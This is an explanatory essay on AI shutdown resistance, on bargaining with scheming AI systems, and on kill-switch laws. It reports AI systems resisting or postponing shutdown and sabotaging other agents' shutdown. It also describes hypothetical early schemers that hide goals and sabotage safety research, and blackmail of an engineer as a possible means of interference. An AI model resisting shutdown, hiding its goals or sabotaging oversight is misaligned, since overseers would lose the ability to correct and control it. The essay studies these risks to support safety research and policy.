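| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
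|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to verify a shutdown request, those that ignored planted requests tended to ignore genuine ones too. A developer that trains a model to stop whenever anyone asks therefore lets any outsider stop it. Signing requests can make a large difference. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests when they were unsigned, but none when they were signed. For its part, the holder of the shutdown mechanism has to sign its orders and keep the signing key safe.

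Some models did not comply with a shutdown request even when it was signed. In the tests based on real conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified that the request was genuine. In one benchmark test, Kimi verified a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Another time, it treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to work faster.

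Models often gave finishing the task as their reason, and on Terminal-Bench 2 their most frequent reason was that the request looked suspicious. On SWE-bench Verified, they gave no reason in about half of the failures. Some failures were closer to clerical errors: in nearly a fifth of the failures in the real conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to comply issued the next command without openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for open refusals would miss many failures. The timing of the request also mattered, but not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek's non-compliance rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a session to 6.1 per cent near the end, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent.

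These tests measure what a model does after an order arrives. A model that talked its operator out of giving the order would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals that the user supplied, not any that the model might have acquired in training. Stopping in the test also did not end a running process. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that, likewise, a model's output can resist a shutdown only if the surrounding program carries it out.

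### Protecting another agent

Financial Express reports on *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 paper in which Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested 17 models. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents and in 8.4 per cent of control runs.

According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers asked the agents only to explore their surroundings, so an unfinished task could not explain the interference, as it might in Palisade's tests. The agents interfered more often when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents were involved, and less often when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

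Interference also fell considerably across all the models when the surroundings presented shutdown as routine, and it almost stopped when the agents had an unrelated task. The second result suggests that 38.3 per cent is a poor estimate of how often busy agents in a company would interfere. But the rate rose again when the task triggered the shutdown, which is the situation of an agent whose job is to manage other agents.

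Training each agent separately may not be enough to prevent interference with shutdown. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group once each accounts for the others' behaviour. A developer's assurance about a single model therefore doesn't automatically extend to a team of models.

### How much a clean test record proves

A clean test record only puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If the rate were p, the chance of 1,000 clean trials would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. A developer with that record can rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence, but a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean about 300 failures in 100,000 shutdowns. The developer would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million.

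The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 trials were 20 variations on each of 50 tasks, and the task alone determined whether the model failed, the developer would in effect have only 50 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 6 per cent. Four of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested had no failures in their 3,000 tests on real conversations, but those tests came from only 50 sessions. The upper limit on their failure rate is therefore between 0.1 and 6 per cent, depending on how much the session affects whether a model fails.

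The trials must also resemble real use, including to the model. Suppose a model interferes with one in ten shutdowns it believes are real, never interferes when it recognises a test, and recognises 99 per cent of tests. Each test then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the model, so it has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row.

Realistic material makes tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.975, and the real conversations averaged 0.79. Transcripts from actual use that the researchers had collected separately scored 0.81. This is encouraging, though the scores measure whether outside judges recognised a test, not whether the tested models did.

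Operators can also learn from ordinary shutdowns, which happen in real use. A company that stops 200 jobs a day and records whether each stop worked accumulates 1,000 trials in five days. Frequent shutdowns also become routine, which was one of the conditions that reduced interference in the study by Knecht and colleagues. However, most of these trials would be temporary stops, and permanent deletions would be the rarest. A system that objected only to permanent deletion would comply with every temporary stop.

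## What the holder of the switch must promise in return

An AI system that gives up its means of resisting shutdown depends on whoever holds the switch. The holder could delete the system without good reason, use its disclosures against it, or withhold a promised payment. A system with its own goals therefore has reason to ask for something in return, but an offer will influence it only if it expects the holder to follow through. People are usually the stronger party today, which makes their promises harder to believe.

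### An offer that looks like a test

Suppose a company asks the system that runs its overnight jobs to reveal any way it has found to disable its off-switch, and offers to pay for the answer. The offer reaches the system as text, and the system may have read many similar offers in tests where nobody meant to pay. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that people routinely lie to AI systems to see how they behave, and that developers control much of what the systems see and believe. The system might also doubt its own judgement of the offer, because developers can train a model on invented documents until it believes them.

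Suppose the system loses 5 units of value by revealing the method, because the company will probably retrain it. If half of such offers are genuine and the rest are tests, the system needs a payment of at least 10. If the company runs 99 tests for every genuine offer, the system needs at least 500. The company cannot keep raising the payment indefinitely, because an implausibly high offer would make the system suspicious, as Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris note in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025).

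Negotiating is also riskier for the system than for the company, because the company keeps whatever it learns while the system by default forgets the conversation. The company can then reword the offer and try it on another copy. If each wording had a 1 per cent chance of getting a confession, 500 attempts would almost certainly produce one.

A system that works in a richer environment has better evidence of whether a promise is real. A company can easily fake an email from a well-known person promising payment, but a live video call is harder to fake, and months of varied work on the open internet are harder still. However, the freedom to work in such an environment also makes the system harder to monitor, so a company would be unwise to grant it just to be believed.

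### Why an early system might accept

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris focus mainly on "early schemers", AI systems that hide goals of their own but have less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. In their fictional example, a system in 2028 writes all of a company's software and quietly sabotages some of its safety research. The system never tries to seize power, because it would probably fail. The company never discovers the system's real goals and, later that year, deploys a more capable successor that eventually takes over. If the first system had confessed in exchange for something it wanted, the company might not have deployed the second.

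AI systems as a group may be gaining power over people, but each model is also losing power to its successors. An early scheming model could hope that a successor will share its goals, reward it for past help or let itself be shaped by it. Stastny and colleagues consider all three unreliable. Training may give the next model different goals, and the early model can't agree terms with a successor that doesn't exist yet, whereas it can already negotiate with people. It would also have to shape its successor in secret, when its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted even while working openly.

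Suppose controlling the future is worth 10,000 to the system and resistance has a 1 per cent chance of achieving it, so resistance is worth 100. A payment of 200 that the system considers 60 per cent likely to arrive is worth 120, so it does better to accept. A successor with a 40 per cent chance of success would want at least 4,000, even from a company it trusted completely. Deals with stronger systems may still be possible if they gain little from having more than a modest amount.

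In return for payment, the system might demonstrate its hidden abilities, stop sabotaging research, report security flaws, reveal the signals its copies use to collude, and not try to take over the company.

### Promises to a party that cannot sue

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't sue a company for breaking a promise. Salib and Goldstein would change the law to allow this. Two other arrangements would rely on people who can already sue.

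Stastny and colleagues propose a foundation whose trustees represent the interests of AI systems. The company donates money to the foundation for a particular system, and the trustees and the system decide together how to spend it, excluding anything illegal or dangerous. The system then has to trust the foundation more than the company. Because the law was not designed for such a body, its founders would need to choose trustees who care about the task.

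Nardo, in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), describes a scheme that came out of a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil. It has four steps:

1. The AI system names several people whom it trusts to keep their word, preferably in different countries.
2. The company signs a separate contract with each of them. The person undertakes to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company. The company undertakes to pay that person if the system behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably.
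3. Each person promises the system to spend the payment as it asks. No court would enforce this promise.
4. If the company doesn't pay, each person can sue it under ordinary contract law, and has promised to spend any settlement as the system asks.

The person's undertaking in the second step matters because a contract normally needs obligations on both sides. The three arrangements require the system to trust different things:

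| | Who can sue the company | What the system has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Direct promise, with new legal rights | The system | Courts in a new kind of case against people |
| Foundation | The trustees | An unusual charter and the trustees' good faith |
| Weil's scheme | Each person who signed | Ordinary contract law and that person's word |

Naming several people protects the system from losing everything, but it doesn't raise the average payment. If each of five people is 80 per cent likely to keep their word, independently of the others, the chance that all five break it is about 1 in 3,000. The expected payment is still only 80 per cent of the money. And if the legal system collapsed, all five contracts would become worthless.

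None of these arrangements proves to the system that anyone has signed anything, because a company that can fake an offer can also fake a contract, a charter or a letter from a trustee.

### When developers should not lie

Companies could make genuine offers easier to recognise by restricting when they lie. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies that a company could adopt separately or together. He wants rules that a model can work out for itself and that still let developers test models with fake opportunities to seize power, which can expose dangerous behaviour.

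The first policy forbids deception about deals. A company could still pretend to leave its servers unguarded, but could not pretend to offer payment for a confession. The policy would also cover offers of payment for safety research, requests for consent and promises made during AI welfare research. Finnveden would not repeat one experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide a behaviour, because it resembled a real negotiation and nobody followed through when the model confessed.

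Under the second policy, the company picks a sequence of characters, an "honesty string", and never lies to a model when the string is present. It announces the string publicly so that models learn it in training, and it blocks users from including it in their messages. In the earlier example, where only 1 offer in 100 was genuine, the system needed a payment of 500. If 9 in 10 offers carrying the string were genuine, it would need only about 5.6.

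Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check a cryptographic key without outside tools, which someone could tamper with. The signed orders in the tests by Biyani and colleagues relied on such a tool. A signature also shows only who sent a message, while the honesty string would add a public promise that the sender is telling the truth.

The third policy compensates a model that helps the company to its own detriment, especially if the company deceived it. A system that confesses in response to a fake offer would still be compensated, so it could treat every offer as if it were real. The company would store the model and, if possible, the conversation, so that investigators with better tools could later work out what the model deserved. Compensation has to have a ceiling, because no company could hand over 80 per cent of all future resources to a system that gave up an 80 per cent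 chance of taking over.

Under these policies, developers can't fake an offer to test how a model responds to dishonest ones. Finnveden would let them fake offers to models that know they will face such lies. Developers would then have to choose, for each model, between testing it on everything and being able to negotiate with it.

A model also has to believe that the company really adopted the policy. Early public commitments would help, because people would discuss them online and later models would be trained on those discussions. Thousands of independent comments are harder to fake than a single announcement, though a company that controls the training data could still try.

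### A deal for leaving the switch alone

A company could combine these proposals into a deal with the system that runs its overnight jobs. For one year, the system leaves its off-switch alone and reports every way it finds to get around it. The company stores the system's original weights and pays the foundation enough to be worth 100 to the system. The foundation spends 10 on the system's behalf as soon as an independent auditor confirms that a reported method works, and the other 90 after five years if a review finds no interference.

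Suppose the system thinks the company and foundation are 80 per cent likely to honour the deal. The early payment is then worth 8 to it, which is more than the 5 it loses by confessing. If each year of delay reduces a payment's value to the system by 5 per cent, the late payment is worth about 56. If reviewers would detect interference 80 per cent of the time and raise no false alarms, the system loses about 45 on average by interfering, so the deal deters any interference that would gain it less than that. If each year of delay instead halves the payment's value, the system loses less than 2 by interfering. An impatient system therefore needs earlier payments, which give the company less time to check what it is paying for.

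The company may use the switch at any time, but doing so must not cancel the payment or bring it forward. If a shutdown cancelled the payment, the system would have a reason to prevent one, and if it brought the payment forward, the system would have a reason to provoke one.

Any of the four parties could default:

| Who | How | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | It refuses to pay, or a new owner does | The foundation receives the money at the start |
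| Trustees | They spend it on something else | The charter lets an outside body sue them |
| Auditor | It alleges a breach to please the company | A forfeited fund goes to an unrelated charity |
| System | It interferes without anyone noticing | Later reviewers can re-examine protected records |

The system's other copies also need to know about the deal. Stastny and colleagues suggest adding a summary to each copy's instructions or training the model on documents about the negotiation, which they think is probably the best option. But a developer could implant a false memory the same way, so a copy that remembers a deal still has to decide whether it was really made.

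The system could spend the money dangerously, for instance on computing power for an unsupervised copy of itself. One suggestion in the discussion of Nardo's proposal is to make small, harmless payments now and hold back large ones until society can reliably detect dangerous AI systems. A $100 donation to an established charity, for example, would help build a record of kept promises at little risk.

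### When there is no deal to make

Both sides may negotiate in good faith and still find no terms that suit them. The outcome depends on how much they could gain, how much each believes the other, and whether the human negotiators have the authority to offer what the system requests.

Suppose the system would accept 40 from a company it trusted completely, and the company would pay up to 100 for help it was sure to receive. If each thinks the other only 50 per cent likely to deliver, the system asks for at least 80 and the company offers at most 50, so they can't agree. If each puts the chance at 80 per cent, the system asks for 50, the company would pay up to 80, and any price in between suits both. In general, let m be the least the system would accept with full trust, W the most the company would pay, and h and a the probabilities that the human side and the AI side deliver. A deal exists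 if

ha ≥ m/W

More trust in one party can therefore make up for less trust in the other. In this example, if the system fully trusts the company, the two can make a deal even if the system is only 40 per cent likely to keep its side of it.

The gains from a deal may be too small. If AI systems improve quickly, one model may have too little to offer and the next may be too strong to need a deal. A system may also want things that people would hate to provide. If its wishes are very easy to satisfy, it may be wrong to make the system earn them, but a company that grants them unconditionally has nothing left to bargain with.

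The chance that the system delivers, *a*, depends mostly on what the company is buying. Evidence is the easiest thing to check. A system that claims to have been hiding an ability can demonstrate it on the spot, and engineers can test a security flaw that it reports. A single copy of the system can provide such evidence in one conversation. The system may still hold something back, but the company can pay for each item as it receives it.

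A promise not to take over covers every copy of a system and every opportunity. If each of 10,000 copies independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 37 per cent. Before any breach, a system that is keeping its word behaves just like one that is waiting for a better moment to break it. A promise to leave a particular switch alone is somewhat easier to check, because seals and protected records can reveal tampering.

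A company can avoid part of this difficulty by paying a system to reveal the flaws it could use to interfere, instead of paying it to promise not to use them. Once engineers have fixed a flaw, nobody needs to trust the system not to exploit it. Stastny and colleagues would leave the rest of the difficulty to later investigators with better tools. They add that a system with money in the fund has a reason to want people to stay in control, because otherwise it probably wouldn't get paid.

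### An experiment with real money

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes a small deal of this kind, tested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. In one version, they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model accepted the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and they donated $4,000 on its behalf.

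Offering the model money made no more difference than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. A hearing may therefore be worth more to some models than payment, and it costs much less. But the experiment tested only one model and did not include an off-switch. Finnveden also points out that the original instructions contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models, so the researchers kept their promise within a partly invented situation.

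### What Anthropic has promised its retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The company also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. It made these commitments partly for safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

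Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise the process and support users who valued particular models. Anthropic did both. It did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying customers can still use the model, and the company gave Opus 3 a place to publish essays after the model asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

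Anthropic has continued to retire models. Its *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026 and that Opus 4.5 will follow in January 2027. The company hopes to make past models available again but gives no date.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights ends if the company does, and suggests binding someone else to take over the duty. Otherwise, a model that believed the pledge would have an interest in the company's survival, and that interest might sometimes differ from the public's.

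Anthropic's pledge also does not depend on a model's cooperation. It covers all released models, including any that resisted shutdown. The pledge can make shutdown less bad for a model, but it does not penalise resistance, because a model that interferes is still kept in storage.

### Whether a reversible shutdown helps

Suppose that running is worth V to a system and deletion is worth nothing. If the holder stores the system instead, with a probability r of restarting it, and running later is worth a fraction k of running now, the system gains

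V(1 − rk)

by preventing the shutdown. With V at 100, certain deletion makes this gain 100. A stored system with an even chance of restarting, and no hurry, gains 50. Storage does little for a system with an urgent task, just as it does little for one that hardly expects a restart. If k is 0.1, the system gains 90 by preventing the shutdown even when a restart is certain. A promise to restart a system by a certain date would therefore do more than a promise to keep its weights.

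Reversibility can have a larger effect on a helpful system that would resist shutdown because its overseer might be wrong. In the Off-Switch Game's running example, the robot bypassed the human if the human chose wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time. Suppose people later discover every good act that they wrongly stopped and recover 80 per cent of its value. If the human's error rate is e, waiting is then worth 6 − 5.2e, and the robot waits unless the human is wrong more than about 77 per cent of the time.

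Some evidence suggests that finality matters. Agents in the study by Knecht and colleagues interfered more when a shutdown seemed more permanent. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. Anthropic's pledge might have contributed to the change, but so might differences in training. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage the models.

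Models' reports about their own preferences may also reflect training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. In *Fable and Mythos*, he writes that Claude Mythos Preview warned Anthropic's welfare team not to trust such assessments. A better test would put the same model through the same staged shutdown, with and without a believable promise to restart it, and compare how often it interfered.

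### Objections to bargaining

Paying AI systems for good behavior could encourage them to scheme. A critic of Nardo's proposal fears that it would make blackmail more credible, and that the systems best at manipulating people would win the concessions. Transformer gives the example of a company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A system could then scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

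Whether a system gains by scheming in order to confess depends on how likely the company is to catch it first. Suppose a confession earns 5 and a system caught before confessing loses 20. If the company catches 30 per cent of schemers before they confess, the expected value of scheming is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5. If it catches only 10 per cent, the expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. The company can reduce the temptation by paying only for confessions of misconduct that predates the offer, though later models may expect another offer. It can also pay most of the money to every system that keeps the terms, including those with nothing to confess, and refuse to pay anyone for withdrawing a threat.

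A company may also lack the authority to make the deal. It can't promise a share of humanity's future resources, and a government might forbid it to negotiate with a system known to be dangerous. Even promises about its own models are uncertain, because a government can restrict access to them, as the American government did with two of Anthropic's. Companies can reduce this problem by offering only what they control and by paying early, since money that a charity has already received is much harder for a later government or owner to take back.

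Another objection is that a promise made under threat may not bind. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement that one side extracted by a wrongful threat, and a system told to accept the terms or face deletion could reasonably decide that its agreement isn't binding either. A system that will lose a fund if it interferes would still have reason to leave the switch alone, even if it doesn't feel bound. But the company would lose any benefit it might have gained from the system's sense of obligation.

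The threat also makes the agreement less informative. If refusal means deletion, systems with good and bad intentions will all accept. The company learns more if a system that refuses is no worse off than it would have been without the offer. This is difficult because a company may have good reason not to run a system that won't promise to leave its switch alone. It can at least store that system instead of deleting it, and decide whether to run it based on safety, not as a way to force an agreement. Finnveden would avoid threatening AI systems altogether.

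Finally, there may be nobody to bargain with. An agreement with one copy of a model may not bind the others, and the same model may pursue different goals under different instructions. Stastny and colleagues warn that a harmless model might agree to a deal just because it had read about such deals in training. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that systems only need to act as if they could make deals, whatever they experience. That is enough when a company is buying evidence, because it can check the evidence and pay at once. Leaving a switch alone for a year requires much more consistency. If a model's goals change with its instructions, a payment due in five years gives it little reason to behave now, and its operators would do better to spend the money on protecting the switch.

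## Enforcement by law, treaty and outside inspectors

A court, regulator or inspector can make a promise hold when neither party could enforce it alone. In an earlier example, a company stopped developing an AI system because the next version would take 18 of the 20 units they had to divide, even if the present version had promised the company 8. Keeping the promise would leave the next version with 12, so it would gain 6 by breaking it. If a court could make the next version lose more than 6 for breaking the promise, the promise would hold and the company could continue development. If the court succeeded only half the time, the loss would have to exceed 12.

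To enforce the commitment, a court must still be able to penalize the system for a breach once the system is strong enough to ignore the company, though the court doesn't have to be stronger than the system in every way. The court also has to learn of the breach and be willing to punish it. Inspectors can discover a breach but usually can't punish one, so they need the backing of someone who can.

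### How lenders came to trust a king

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how lenders came to trust the Crown, the strongest party in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings repaid loans late or not at all, forced wealthy subjects to lend, and dismissed judges who opposed them. Lenders had no independent court to turn to, so they lent little, and the kings were short of money.

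In the revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament, which also gained more control over spending. An Act of 1701 stopped the monarch from dismissing judges at will. William still commanded the army, but he needed Parliament's money to pay for it. Parliament's threats were also credible, because two kings had lost their thrones within forty years. The Crown could borrow more because others could now stop it from breaking its word. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade.

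The main criticism concerns timing. *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (Clark, 1996) examined returns on land and private loans from 1540 to 1800 and found no break in 1688, which suggests that private property was already secure. This weakens North and Weingast's claim about economic growth more than their narrower claim about public debt. But *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and followed wars more closely than reforms.

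David Stasavage's *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) partly explains when Parliament's legal power to block the Crown reassured lenders. The government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party with closer ties to its creditors, were in power, so Parliament's power reassured lenders most when the people who held it would lose from a default. An outside body with the authority to punish interference with an off-switch would likewise need its own reason to use that authority.

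### What a government can require of a developer

A government has similar power over AI developers, since it can fine them, search their premises and forbid them to trade. It can require a developer to keep its off-switch working and order the developer to use it.

American officials have so far had to restrict AI models without a statute written for the purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department relied on export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports that, for twelve days after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the White House limited the model to partners vetted by the government. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) notes that no federal rule requires developers to keep a working means of intervention. Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that a model can resist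 shutdown only through the program around it. If so, a law can govern the model by regulating the firm that runs that program.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose such a duty. It would cover a company that offers an AI system to others if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

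A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. The company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

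The Secretary could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would check compliance through audits or inspections. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

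### Whether the bill forbids interference

The bill lists "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a system as a covered incident, but does not separately ban it. The company would have to report any interference, and the Secretary could order a stop, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Unintended conduct by a system would otherwise generally qualify as a covered incident only if it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or amounted to a loss of control.

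The definitions cover most of the ways a system could interfere. Hiding its actions from a monitor would fall under the clause on concealment, and disabling the shutdown device would fall under the clause on sabotage. Blackmailing the engineer who was about to order the shutdown is a harder case, because there would be no instruction yet to sabotage. It would probably count as a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

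The penalties would fall on companies, since an AI system can't pay a fine. A company that failed to maintain its off-switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order would face up to $20 million a day. A developer that earned $10 billion a year from a system would take in about $27 million a day, so it could keep the system running, pay the higher fine and still have about $7 million a day in revenue left. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, and executives who defied a judge would risk penalties other than fines. For the largest developers, that threat probably matters more than the fine.

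The bill also excludes much of what happens inside a developer's laboratory. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the initial definition of a covered system includes only systems that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The Secretary could widen the definition of a covered system, but only Congress could change the exception for tests.

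### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act has a rival in the House, the FRONTIER Act, which would also license independent organisations to assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development, with civil or criminal penalties for defiance. California is considering a third power of this kind:

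| | Who could order a stop | What would justify it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from the company's actions | Introduced in the House |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | No bill yet |

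Lieu, who became chair of the House Democratic caucus in November, wants his bill passed before the present Congress ends; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches could attract a supermajority, though he considers this less clear than support for several other measures. President Trump opposes binding rules for AI, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if all of them voted for the bill, they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

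The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. The order did not itself require a kill switch. The agency also had to consider placing such organisations inside developers' laboratories. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

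With most legal duties, nobody learns whether a company has kept them until an emergency, a weakness that continual verification addresses. A shutdown switch that worked in January may fail in June because engineers have moved the model to other servers. An inspector who tests the switch every month would discover the fault within about a month, while one who tests it every year might take a year.

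The agency's recommendations would let officials stop a model immediately, before a court reviews the order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed, and developers could ask a court to suspend the order. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, so a shutdown law could come into force before any organisation has qualified to check the shutdown mechanisms.

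A federal law could also override a state one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but has not published the text of that proposal.

A shutdown power would let British officials reach a dangerous system if it were running in a British data centre. Britain's objection that the power would not reach models abroad is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but a weaker reason to do without it.

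### Two limits that companies set for themselves

A company would not need a regulator if it could bind itself to its promises. Two cases suggest how hard this is when the company also judges whether it has kept them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause work on more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

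The change was public and broke no law. Anthropic had made the promise to itself, under a policy that its own board could amend, so no outsider could hold the company to it. The pledge also became harder to keep as competition increased, because a company that paused would lose customers to rivals that carried on. Suppose a developer loses 10 by pausing alone and 2 if everyone pauses, and it values the safety gained at 5 in either case. It will break a promise to pause alone, but would vote for a law that made everyone pause. A regulator can therefore make a promise easier to keep, as well as punish those who break it.

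In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic's critics might have wanted an outsider to have that kind of authority. The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days the board had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

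The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, but they could not use it without losing the company they were supposed to govern. Employees are free to resign, so their threat to leave was not sabotage, though it put the same kind of pressure on the directors. The case concerned a person's job, not an AI system's shutdown. It is also poor evidence on whether the board was right, since an outside law firm later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It does show that a holder can have every legal right to use a shutdown switch and still be unable to make the shutdown last if the staff, investors and customers all side with the subject. An AI system on which thousands of firms depend might have such allies without recruiting them.

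### A treaty against blinding the other side

States have no government above them, but they have sometimes agreed not to interfere with one another's means of checking a promise. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty called "national technical means of verification". Article XII forbade each party to interfere with the other's lawful use of these, or to impede verification by deliberate concealment.

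In terms of a shutdown mechanism, the article protected the information that would prompt a decision to act and left each side to decide how to respond to a breach. Neither side could appeal to a court, and a joint commission set up to discuss doubts about compliance could not punish anyone.

Both sides had three reasons to respect the ban on interference. Both relied on satellites, so a country that blinded the other's could expect to lose its own. An attack on a satellite would also have been easy to notice, and in a crisis the other side might have taken it for the start of a war. Finally, both sides gained from knowing what the other was building, because a government without that information tends to prepare for the worst.

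The ban proved useful in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989, and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty's protection of satellites had helped expose a breach of its other terms, but correcting the breach took most of a decade and a change in relations between the two countries.

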